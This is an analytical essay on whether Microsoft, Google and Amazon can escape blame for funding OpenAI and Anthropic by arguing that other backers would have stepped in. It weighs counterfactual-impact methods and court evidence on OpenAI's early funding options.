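# Would Someone Else Have Funded OpenAI and Anthropic? Replaceability and Blame for Microsoft, Google and Amazon

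## The defence and the companies it concerns

OpenAI and Anthropic are American frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes a competing family of models called Claude. Training and running such models takes a great deal of compute (chips, data centres and electricity). Both labs have got much of their compute and money from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. These three are hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale and rent out the machines inside them.

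Some critics blame Microsoft, Google and Amazon for speeding up the development of a risky technology by funding OpenAI and Anthropic. A common answer, the replaceability defence, is that a funder deserves less blame, or none, because another company would have funded the lab in its place. People reason the same way about selling weapons or taking a job they have doubts about.

### Who funded whom

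Microsoft, Google and Amazon have put roughly $118 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, OpenAI's first large corporate backer, owns about 27% of OpenAI, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's quarterly report to US regulators. Microsoft also invested in Anthropic in November 2025, according to IT之家's *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's results. Amazon has invested the most. It owns about 5% of OpenAI, according to Mwachia's *Amazon Deepens AI Bet With $50 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026). Amazon also owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026), which cites Anthropic's IPO prospectus.

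| Money paid in, in billions of dollars | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11.8 | 5 | 16.8 |
| Google | – | 33 | 33 |
| Amazon | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| Total | 61.8 | 56 | 117.8 |

Microsoft's OpenAI figure covers payments up to 31 March 2026, by which time the company had paid most of the $13 billion it promised. Google's figure includes about $10 billion of shares it bought when Anthropic went public in November 2026. Microsoft also bought Anthropic shares then, so its true total is somewhat higher.

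These sums are very large for the labs but less so for the funders. Amazon's chief executive said the company would spend $220 billion in 2026 (Gerut, 2026). Since 2023, Amazon has put less than a third of that amount into the two labs combined.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so neither company can use them to make Anthropic slow down or hold back a model. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly "strategic business partners". Amazon and Google may have other leverage as suppliers, but without a vote, their blame depends more on their original decisions to invest and to supply.

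### Why a frontier lab needs outside backers

OpenAI began as a non-profit, with $1 billion pledged by wealthy donors. By 2019 its leaders had decided that this was too little. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn 2019) gives several reasons. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the way to more general AI was to keep increasing the data in their experiments, which required more and more servers. Leading researchers were also expensive, and OpenAI paid its research director more than $1.9 million in 2016. Elon Musk, the largest early donor, had cut back his commitment in 2018. Many of OpenAI's rivals belonged to companies with cloud businesses, so they did not pay market rates for computing time. OpenAI had to pay those rates or find a cloud company as a partner. It set up a for-profit arm in March 2019 to raise outside capital, and Microsoft invested $1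 billion that July.

Anthropic's position in 2026 is different because it now has large revenues, which reached $16.28 billion in the first half of the year. Over the same six months it spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and future models, about four times what it cost to run its existing models for customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It still depends on hyperscalers and other cloud companies for data centres. A lab can therefore outgrow its need for a partner's cash but still need the partner's data centres, so a claim that someone else would have met the lab's needs has to fit the needs it had at the time.

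### Money, compute and customers

A strategic partner is an investor that also supplies the lab with compute or sells its models. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are strategic partners, whereas the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, which joined the first round of investment in OpenAI's for-profit arm, supplies only money. The three partners provide money, compute and customers, each of which may be replaceable to a different degree.

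Money ought to be the easiest contribution to replace, since one investor's dollar buys as much as another's. The February 2026 round in which Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion also brought in $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank (Belkhit, *AWS Secures a Strategic Advantage Through Its Latest OpenAI Partnership Extension*, 2026). Anthropic's stock-market listing was to raise $81.3 billion more. This is good evidence about late funding rounds but poor evidence about early ones, because investors in 2026 were buying into companies with famous products and billions in sales. Earlier backers had helped to build those businesses, and no such sales existed in 2019.

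Compute is harder to replace at short notice, because data centres take a long time to build and few companies own enough of them. In the Amazon deal, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. AI companies measure data centres by the electricity they draw, and two gigawatts is about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Even the hyperscalers run short of capacity. Gerut reports that Amazon cannot meet demand despite its $220 billion. If every large supplier is already full, a lab that loses one can move to another only if the new supplier turns away a customer or builds more data centres.

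Customers are the least obvious of the three. A business that already rents servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft can buy Claude through the same account, and the cloud company keeps a fee. According to Lichtenberg, such sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic would not have lost all of that 44% without its partners, because some of these customers would have bought from it directly and, since all three clouds sell Claude, some would have moved from one cloud to another. The 2023 figure also suggests that customers were a small part of what a partner could offer Anthropic when Amazon first invested.

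In practice, the money, computing and help with sales come together. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI made Azure the preferred cloud platform for OpenAI's research and Microsoft the preferred partner for selling the results, so some of the cash was likely to return to Microsoft as payment for computing. Microsoft's $5 billion investment in Anthropic came with Anthropic's promise to buy $30 billion of Azure services. Replacing such a partner would take another company that offered all three, or several companies whose offers fitted together. The existence of willing investors shows only that the money could have been replaced.

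### The charge

The first of the two charges against the hyperscalers as funders is that their money and compute sped up a race. With more of both, a lab can train a stronger model sooner, and its competitors then spend more to keep up. Critics worry that this leaves less time to test the systems, learn how to control them and write rules for them. In 2019, Kahn described Microsoft's $1 billion as a "war chest" for OpenAI against Google, Facebook and the Chinese companies Tencent and Baidu.

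The other part is that the funding put the labs under pressure to release products. The labs' own circumstances give this some support. Anthropic must pay for much of its future cloud capacity whether or not it uses it, and told prospective shareholders that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to do so. Amazon at first made $35 billion of its OpenAI investment conditional on either a stock-market listing or a major AI breakthrough, according to 张, in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese article based on *Financial Times* reporting. Amazon then paid the full amount although neither had happened, so the condition may have mattered less than it appeared. This does not prove that a lab released any particular model too early, but it does show how the terms of a deal could plausibly make a lab rush.

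Google and Amazon also build their own AI models, Gemini and Nova, which compete with Claude. Any blame they might deserve for that is separate from blame for funding another company's lab, and the replaceability defence as stated here applies only to the funding.

### The defence as an argument

Set out in steps, the defence runs as follows.

1. If the company had refused, another funder would have given the lab about the same money, compute and customers at about the same time.
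2. If another funder would have done that, the company deserves less blame for the results of its funding, or none.
3. So the company deserves less blame, or none.

Step 1 is the factual premise and step 2 is the moral premise. The conclusion depends on both, and either can be false while the other is true.

The factual premise may be false for Microsoft's early funding of OpenAI. Windows Central's *Satya Nadella bet billions on OpenAI when no one else would* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said not many others would have taken the bet that Microsoft took on the company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has testified that no one else was willing. Altman was praising a business partner with hindsight, so his remark is weak evidence by itself. But if both men are right, no replacement was waiting, and Microsoft cannot use the defence for its early funding even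 if the moral premise is sound. Microsoft also weakens its own defence when it takes credit for a bet that nobody else would make.

Even if the factual premise is certain, the moral premise needs its own argument. Suppose a pharmacist sells poison to a man who has said he will use it on his brother, and the shop across the road would have sold him the same bottle. Most people would still blame the pharmacist, and if they are right, the presence of a replacement does not always remove blame. The hyperscalers' position is different, because the pharmacist knows that a murder will follow, whereas a company that funds an AI lab faces an uncertain risk of harm and a fair prospect of benefit.

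Both premises also have stronger and weaker versions. A replacement might have offered half the money, or all the money but no data centres, or the whole package two years later. The defence could then excuse a funder, at most, for the part of the outcome that would have happened anyway. To escape blame entirely, a funder needs a nearly perfect replacement and a strong moral premise. Weaker versions of both premises can support a claim to somewhat less blame.

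Even if the defence fails, the hyperscalers are not necessarily to blame. Their critics would still have to show that the funding sped up the race and that the speed was harmful. A funder might also argue that its money did good, for instance by keeping a more careful lab among the leaders. A company could use this separate defence even if it was the only possible backer.

### Four questions about blame

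The demand that Microsoft, Google or Amazon should "take the blame" conflates four questions: whether the company acted wrongly, whether it is blameworthy, how much blame it deserves, and whether it owes repair. All four assume that a company can deserve blame in its own right, apart from the executives who made the decisions. The availability of a replacement funder may greatly affect the answer to one of these questions and barely affect the answer to another.

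Whether the act was wrong depends on the reasons for and against it. Someone who judges an act purely by the difference it makes will care a lot about whether someone else would have done the same, since a refusal that changes nothing prevents no harm. This matters much less to someone who thinks there are projects one should simply not take part in.

A person can do the wrong thing without being blameworthy. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle has made a harmful mistake but has a complete excuse. Blameworthiness depends on what the agent knew, what it could have found out and why it acted. Evidence found years later that someone else would have invested therefore does little to excuse a funder. If a company invested for profit and never asked whether anyone else would, the likelihood of another bidder was not one of its reasons.

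The amount of blame is a matter of comparison. A court may convict both a robber and the getaway driver but give them different sentences. The hyperscalers likewise differ in how much they gave and how early, and the replaceability defence is most naturally a claim that a company deserves less blame.

A company can owe repair even if it is not to blame. Someone who trips and breaks a neighbour's window isn't blameworthy but should still pay for the glass. For a funder, repair might mean compensating people whom a lab's models have harmed, or paying for safety research. What the company gained may matter here as well as what it caused. Lichtenberg put Amazon's and Google's combined paper profit on Anthropic at roughly $260 billion. Bishop reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to the end of September 2026, about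 11% of Microsoft's total. A rival that would have invested but never did has none of these gains. A company that could show it was entirely replaceable would still have them, and would have to explain why none of the money should go towards repairing the harm.

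## How to calculate the difference one funder makes

The replaceability defence depends on a factual claim about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the funder refused. Green investors face the same problem, which they call additionality. *Additionality* (Breitenfellner and Gohm, 2025) gives the example of a company that issues a green bond to pay for wind turbines. If the company would have built the turbines anyway, the bond has no additional impact.

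Nobody can observe the world in which the funder refused, so any figure for counterfactual impact is an estimate. The simplest estimates account only for whether another funder would have stepped in. Better ones also account for what that funder would otherwise have done with its money, and how late or incomplete its funding would have been.

### The simple calculation

Much of the reasoning about replacement comes from work on choosing a career. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity in the developing world. Such jobs are competitive, so if Sophie turned hers down, the charity would hire somebody slightly less efficient, who might save nine. Sophie therefore makes a difference of one life a week. MacAskill separately considers whether harm and integrity give someone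 reasons to refuse a job that another person would take.

The same subtraction works for a funder. If a company gives a lab $10 billion, and the lab would otherwise have raised $9 billion elsewhere at the same time, the company has added $1 billion.

This assumes that a replacement is certain to appear, which is often false. The careers charity 80,000 Hours used to present replaceability in this simple way, sometimes as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. It later apologised in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), arguing that replaceability shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, by an unknown amount. An employer may fail to find another candidate at the same salary, or may find someone much worse. Even if half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the remaining harm is still large.

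### The chain of replacements

A replacement also has to come from somewhere. If Sophie takes the charity job, the person she displaces goes to work elsewhere and may displace somebody there. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, named this the Iteration Effect and argued that a proper analysis has to count every step. The forum post *Replaceability with differing priorities* writes the steps as a sum:

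(you in job P − A in job P) + (A in job R − C in job R) + (C in job S − D in job S) + …

Here A is the person you displace from job P. A then takes job R from C, and so on. The first bracket is the simple calculation. The later brackets can be large, especially if someone along the chain ends up in a job that would otherwise have stayed empty.

GiveWell, which recommends health charities to donors, uses a short version of this chain to decide on grants. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) considers a programme that gives children malaria medicine. GiveWell puts the chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay in its place at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. If GiveWell paid, the other funder's money would go to that funder's next project, which GiveWell estimates to be about 14% as valuable. Leaving out GiveWell's other adjustments, a dollar spent in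 Togo therefore achieves 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.14), or about 44% of what it appears to achieve. In Sokoto the figure is about 83%.

When a reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, a staff member replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". Better evidence comes from what happened after a funder said no. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) notes that other funders paid for some of the bed-net distributions that one charity had considered but not funded.

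The chain matters a lot when the replacement would be a rival company. Suppose two hyperscalers, A and B, each have $10 billion to spend. If A funds a frontier lab, B spends its money on its own AI models. If A refuses, B funds the lab and A spends its money on its own models. Either way, $20 billion goes into AI, but A's choice affects which company has a stake in the lab and which has the stronger models of its own, so it may change who leads.

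That result depends on what each company would do with its money if it didn't fund the lab. Suppose instead that A would return its $10 billion to shareholders, while B would spend its $10 billion on its own models. If A refuses to fund the lab, B funds it and AI receives $10 billion. If A funds the lab, B spends its money on its own models and AI receives $20 billion. A's funding doubles the money going into AI, even though A is perfectly replaceable as the lab's backer. If the companies' plans were reversed, A's funding would halve the total.

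A company accused of speeding up the race needs to show that another company would have backed the same lab, and to say what that other company did with the money instead. Google or Amazon could easily have spent it on its own competing models.

Economists can estimate how much one more participant adds to the total in a large market, and 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* applies their method to jobs. One more person looking for work in an industry lowers wages slightly, so some other workers leave and employers create some extra jobs. If workers and employers respond equally strongly, the industry gains half a job. If the number of places is fixed, as with training posts for doctors, it gains almost none. By the same reasoning, an extra dollar offered to AI labs could add anything from nothing to a dollar to their total funding, and a shortage of spare compute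 would reduce that amount.

This method works best with many buyers and sellers. For a highly specialised job with few suitable candidates, the article suggests that one more worker may add close to one job. Funding a frontier lab is more like the specialised case because very few companies can do it, so an average from a large market would poorly predict what any of them would do.

### Probability, delay, amount and terms

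A funder can be more or less replaceable, depending on whether another backer would have stepped in, how soon, with how much money or compute, and on what terms. A new backer might require the lab to use only its data centres, press for faster releases, or ask for stricter safety testing than the original funder did. Different terms can therefore count for or against the original funder, but the later or smaller the replacement would have been, the more the original funder boosted the lab.

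An invented example shows how probability and delay combine. Suppose a company is deciding whether to fund a lab and expects the following if it refuses.

| Outcome after a refusal (invented figures) | Probability | Delay in months | Probability × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement comes soon | 50% | 4 | 2.0 |
| Replacement comes later | 30% | 12 | 3.6 |
| No replacement for three years | 20% | 36 | 7.2 |
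| Expected delay | | | 12.8 |

The company could truthfully say that there was an 80% chance of a replacement within a year, and that the single most likely delay was only four months. Yet the expected delay is 12.8 months, so funding the lab brings its work forward by more than a year on average. The 20% chance that nobody steps in for three years accounts for 7.2 of those months. The result is sensitive to that probability, and moving ten percentage points from the bottom row to the top one cuts the expected delay to 9.6 months.

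The lab's runway, the time before it runs out of money, also matters. If the runway is six months, a four-month wait for a replacement causes no interruption. The other two delays cause interruptions of 6 and 30 months, and the expected interruption falls to 7.8 months. The unlikely case now accounts for 6 of those months, more than three quarters.

A smaller replacement has the opposite effect. If the early replacement for the lab with no runway brings only half the money, then over three years the lab loses all its funding for four months and half of it for the remaining 32, the equivalent of 20 months without money. The expected loss rises from 12.8 months of funding to 20.8. Measured this way, getting half the money soon is worse for the lab than getting all of it a year late.

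These figures are for one lab. If its competitors continue at the same speed, delaying the lab by a year may delay the most advanced AI by much less than a year, or not at all if the lab is behind.

The probabilities also have to assume that the company has refused, because a refusal can affect other investors. GiveWell found that its money sometimes displaces other funders and sometimes attracts them. In one of its hypothetical examples, a grant towards a $20 million programme for treating parasites would probably lead a drug company to donate $3 million of medicine. A large technology company's backing may similarly reassure other investors, so its refusal could make a replacement less likely than the number of interested investors would suggest.

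### The dispute over a 2017 grant to OpenAI

An early grant to OpenAI led to a real argument of this kind. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017), a grantmaker concerned with risks from advanced AI, recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, especially from a say in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget because OpenAI had significant other funding.

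People on an online forum later disagreed about whether the grant had sped up AI. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for much of Open Philanthropy's work, thought it had not. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the money at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have run low on money sooner, and so would have raised more and created its for-profit arm before 2019, though its first donors might have given more instead. He hoped the grant had slowed AI down.

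The 0% figure is of limited use because OpenAI had been running for more than a year by March 2017. A critic on the forum asked a better question, whether OpenAI would have had a result impressive enough to attract Microsoft's $1 billion before its money ran out. The critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a very impressive model.

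On those numbers, $30 million buys 30 draws and a 26% chance of at least one success. If OpenAI already had $100 million, the grant would raise its chance of success from about 63% to about 73%. If it had $1 billion, success would already be almost certain, and the grant would make practically no difference. The critic accepted that the effect would be small if OpenAI had access to much more money.

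Moskovitz replied that OpenAI would have needed only another $30 million to keep going, and that investors would pay that much for a far less impressive result than Microsoft wanted for $1 billion. He had also seen another AI research company, Vicarious, raise money on a good story and modest progress. In theory, OpenAI could also have drawn on its first donors' pledges.

The disagreement depends largely on how firm those pledges were, and Musk's 2018 funding cut suggests that OpenAI could not count on all of the money. Moskovitz was also defending a grant made with his own fortune. Even so, a $30 million gap is much easier to fill than a $1 billion one, so his case for a quick replacement is stronger than it would be for Microsoft's 2019 investment.

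The money may have been the easiest part of the grant to replace. Another donor could have given $30 million without asking for a board seat or caring much about safety. If Karnofsky's presence on the board made OpenAI more careful, the grant made a difference even if OpenAI would have raised the same amount elsewhere.

### Judging the funder by what it could know

An estimate of replaceability is relevant to blame only if it is ex ante, meaning based on what the funder could have known when it decided. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy could have known that wealthy donors had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, but not that Musk would cut back a year later. A fair judgement of how replaceable it should have considered its money must therefore use the pledges as they stood in 2017.

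The same rule stops a funder from benefiting from luck. Suppose the company in the invented example funds the lab, and years later a rival reveals that it had secretly been ready to sign within four months. A refusal would have caused a delay of only four months, but the rule uses the 12.8 months expected when the company made its decision.

Later events can also be misleading evidence, because the funding helped produce them. Investors wanted a share of OpenAI once it had a famous product, but Microsoft's funding helped it build that product. Their interest therefore doesn't show that someone else would have funded OpenAI in 2019 if Microsoft hadn't.

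What a funder could have known includes what it could have found out by asking. 80,000 Hours suggests that job applicants ask an employer what it would do if it could not hire them, and an investor can ask a lab who else is interested. But a lab that is raising money has reason to exaggerate other investors' interest to get a better price, so a funder that believes the lab will tend to overestimate its own replaceability. Written offers and rivals' spare capacity at the time are better evidence.

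## Court records on OpenAI's alternatives, 2015 to 2023

Most of the direct evidence on who else might have backed OpenAI comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Musk alleged that they had turned a charity he helped to found into a business, and he also sued Microsoft for helping them. The case made many internal emails and memos public, and Altman, Nadella and other executives testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. OpenAI won because Musk had sued too late, according to an interview with its lead lawyer in The American Lawyer (2026), so the result does not settle whether OpenAI had other options.

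On this evidence, Microsoft was easy to replace as a source of cheap computing in 2016 and 2017, since Amazon and Google also supplied OpenAI with computing in its early years. It was probably not easy to replace as the source of $1 billion in 2019, because all of OpenAI's other investors that year had together put in less than a fifth as much.

OpenAI's founders applied similar reasoning to themselves. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

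### Cheap computing from Amazon and Microsoft, 2015 and 2016

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it listed Amazon's cloud business among its donors. Nadella emailed his team within hours to ask whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and found a Microsoft presentation from August 2016 that described Amazon's deal with OpenAI. The deal gave OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million and was due for renewal that September.

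Microsoft offered slightly more. Its draft terms appear in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of the released emails on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI would pay $10 million over three years for computing with a list price of $60 million, and would promote Azure to other researchers and developers. Musk replied that the terms made him feel "nauseous". Within four days Microsoft had dropped the promotion requirement and agreed that either side could leave at any time.

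If Amazon had renewed its deal on the old terms, Microsoft would have added only $10 million of computing at list price to what OpenAI could have had anyway, a sixth of what Microsoft supplied. Amazon might have offered less. Altman told Musk that Amazon had become difficult about the terms, especially marketing, and that its technology was not very good anyway. But Amazon was still negotiating, and it had much the same reason as Microsoft to want OpenAI as a customer. The Microsoft presentation mentioned a "halo effect" for Azure's new GPUs, the chips researchers use to train AI models, and the chance to attract developers. Any ambitious cloud company could expect similar benefits.

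Microsoft knew all this when it made its offer, since its own presentation described Amazon's deal. It could reasonably have believed at the time that OpenAI would get cheap computing with or without Microsoft.

### The request that Microsoft refused, 2017 and 2018

OpenAI used up its discounted computing quickly. It was training software to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, and in June 2017 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that it needed ten times as many GPUs within two months. Altman wrote to Nadella that August asking for far more help. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) quotes his estimate of about $300 million of computing at list prices. He said OpenAI could pay for some of it, "but not that much". The estimate was five times the size of the 2016 deal.

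Jason Zander, who ran Azure, opposed the deal. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*, he told Nadella that it would make sense only if it directly brought in more than $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently another way. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI signed a contract with Google for the Dota project instead.

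Microsoft's refusal of OpenAI, followed by Google supplying it, is the closest thing in the records to a direct test of the factual premise. The switch took seven months at most. Altman made his request to Microsoft in August 2017, and OpenAI had already left Azure for Google when Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote about the lab in March 2018, as GeekWire reported from Scott's testimony. The refusal doesn't seem to have delayed the research either, since Altman said in April 2018 that the five-player Dota system was doing better than he had expected. Google sold OpenAI computing even though it was the company that OpenAI's founders most wanted to beat.

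But no public document seems to give the price OpenAI paid Google or the amount of computing it received. If Google gave a smaller discount than Microsoft would have, the refusal cost OpenAI money it could have spent on other research. Renting machines to a company is also a much smaller commitment than investing $1 billion in it, so Google's willingness to do business in 2017 is weak evidence that it would have invested in 2019.

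Microsoft's executives kept discussing OpenAI until January 2018. Altman had proposed that OpenAI share its technology with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, in return for more sponsorship. Xbox was interested but could not easily afford the research. Nadella could not tell what OpenAI was researching or how it would help Microsoft. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited the lab a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

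Microsoft's executives worried mainly about Amazon. One of them reported that OpenAI's people had recently been "across the lake", meaning at Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon, criticise Azure in public and then produce a big innovation that Microsoft's competitors could use. Scott also feared that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff", but he doubted that keeping OpenAI's goodwill was worth the price.

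These emails are good evidence that Microsoft thought OpenAI could find another supplier, but weaker evidence that Amazon was ready to be that supplier. Nobody in the published exchange described an Amazon offer, and a customer asking for a discount gains by being seen with a competitor. OpenAI eventually went to Google. Microsoft's executives expected a rival to step in and disliked the prospect, but still said no, which undercuts the idea that a company in that position might as well go ahead itself.

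### Donors, Musk and Tesla

OpenAI originally planned to run on donations. Brockman and Altman meant to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover "whatever anyone else doesn't provide". Musk gave the non-profit less than $45 million, and all its other donors together gave a little over $90 million, according to an OpenAI blog post quoted by Fortune (2024). The total, about $135 million, was less than a seventh of the announced sum. The shortfall also matters to the dispute over Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, because part of that dispute was whether OpenAI could have drawn on its founders' pledges.

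Musk's support began to fail before 2018, the date outsiders reported. In September 2017, six months after Open Philanthropy recommended its grant, the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company in which Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. When Brockman and Sutskever objected, he wrote that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until they committed to staying. Altman testified that Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million, leaving OpenAI with very little time before it ran out of money (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Vinod Khosla, whose firm later invested in OpenAI, similarly said that Musk "reneged because he wanted to be in control" (Fortune, 2026).

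Musk's departure also made it harder for OpenAI to raise money from others. Altman told the jury that it raised questions about OpenAI's funding and that people wondered whether Musk would "take a vengeance on us" (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). A refusal by Microsoft in 2019 might also have put off other investors.

In September 2017 the founders disagreed about how much donors would give. Shivon Zilis, who passed messages between Musk and OpenAI, reported that Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had apparently suggested he might give much more if OpenAI remained a non-profit, and Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. Altman later testified that he and Brockman raised about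 $50 million from charitable donors, so his estimate was closer.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued at the trial that philanthropists could have paid for OpenAI's computing, noting that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Stanford is a poor comparison because it has had more than a century to produce wealthy graduates. OpenAI's own fundraising is a better one, since it announced $1 billion and raised about $135 million. Donors could probably have kept a smaller lab alive, but nothing suggests that they would have matched Microsoft's funding.

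Tesla, Musk's car company, might have funded OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2024), after talks on a for-profit company failed, Musk proposed that OpenAI become part of Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion that would then grow exponentially. This is the only known proposal from another company on the scale of Microsoft's 2019 investment. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and OpenAI rejected the proposal.

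Tesla could have provided the same amount of money, but on different terms. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work, wanted OpenAI to help speed up Tesla's development of self-driving cars, and thought revenue from the cars could then pay for AI research. OpenAI would have had a very different programme, inside a company that Musk ran. The $1 billion figure comes from OpenAI's own account, published while Musk was suing it.

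The offer had probably lapsed by 2019 in any case. In December 2018 Musk wrote in an email that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and gave it a 0% chance of mattering beside Google without a dramatic change. Altman testified that the email was "burned into my memory", according to Quartz. Musk was competing with OpenAI for researchers by then, but he knew the lab well. His pessimism shows how unattractive it could look to a rich and informed backer seven months before Microsoft invested.

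### The $1 billion of 2019

After Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI looked for investors. It had already dropped a plan to raise money by selling digital tokens, which had worried its safety team and which Musk had refused to support. Brockman had told Musk in January that the people he was talking to had a "very large appetite for investments". In March, Zilis reported that four or five large companies were interested in investing, with returns capped at 50 times their money, and seemed willing "just for access reasons". This is the strongest evidence in the emails that other companies were competing with Microsoft to invest in OpenAI.

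The interest shrank when it was time to invest. By late April 2018, Altman expected the first round to be largely "Reid money", from LinkedIn co-founder and Microsoft board member Reid Hoffman, with some companies possibly joining. Later that year he told Scott over dinner that OpenAI was raising $500 million. When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, it named only Hoffman and Khosla Ventures as investors. Microsoft may have been one of the four or five companies, since OpenAI was already describing its commercial plans to Scott in March 2018.

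Microsoft's $1 billion made up 85% of the capital in the partnership, according to GeekWire, so the total was about $1.176 billion and the other partners had contributed about $176 million. That is roughly a third of the $500 million Altman was trying to raise, which fits his testimony that the first sale of equity fell far short of what OpenAI wanted. The $176 million would have paid for less than 60% of the computing he had asked Microsoft for in 2017, at list prices.

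Microsoft may have crowded out other investors. In December 2018 Altman was already arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, and by early March 2019 he was discussing a "multi-billion dollar investment". A lab that expects that much from one partner has less reason to seek money from others. The $176 million that other investors paid may therefore be less than they would have paid if Microsoft had refused.

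OpenAI also had time to look for another funder. Altman told Musk in December 2018 that it had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. If Microsoft had refused in July 2019, OpenAI would have had about 17 months before its money ran out. It was still a Google customer, so it would not have lost access to computing. A refusal would probably have slowed the lab without closing it.

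The slowdown could still have been large, because Microsoft supplied machines as well as money. Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. A replacement funder would have needed to build something similar or pay another company to do it. Google had the expertise but also had to supply its own AI labs. There is no sign in the emails that Amazon, which had the data centres, was considering a supercomputer for OpenAI.

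Microsoft's reasons for investing had little to do with other bidders. In June 2019 Scott emailed Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training AI models. *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) reports that Scott blamed poor infrastructure for the six months Microsoft had taken to train one of its models, and thought the company was "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella sent the email to the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, to explain why he wanted the deal. Hood expected Microsoft to earn far more from OpenAI's use of Azure than from its capped return on the investment.

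According to Nadella's deposition, Gates was clear about "wanting us to just do our own", meaning that Microsoft should build its AI in-house. Scott and Hood told the board that this would be "time-consuming and risky" because Microsoft lacked experience and talent. Nadella and Scott also thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than other approaches.

Gates's plan is a good guide to what Microsoft would have done with the money after a refusal. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to take scarce machines from its own AI teams. The investment therefore moved computing power from teams that Scott considered years behind to a lab that he and Nadella considered more promising. Microsoft's total spending on AI might have been similar without the deal, but the most advanced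 models probably arrived sooner because of it.

### Nadella's claim that nobody else was willing

Nadella told the jury he was proud that Microsoft had taken risks when "no one else was willing to sponsor" OpenAI, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Eight years earlier, Microsoft executives had feared that Amazon would sponsor the lab.

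Taken literally, the claim is false. Amazon sponsored OpenAI before Microsoft did, Google supplied it after Microsoft refused, and Hoffman and Khosla Ventures invested in it before Microsoft. The claim is much more plausible if it is limited to the $1 billion investment in 2019. The fear in January 2018 was that Amazon would take over a computing contract, and Amazon could have wanted OpenAI as a famous customer without wanting to own part of it.

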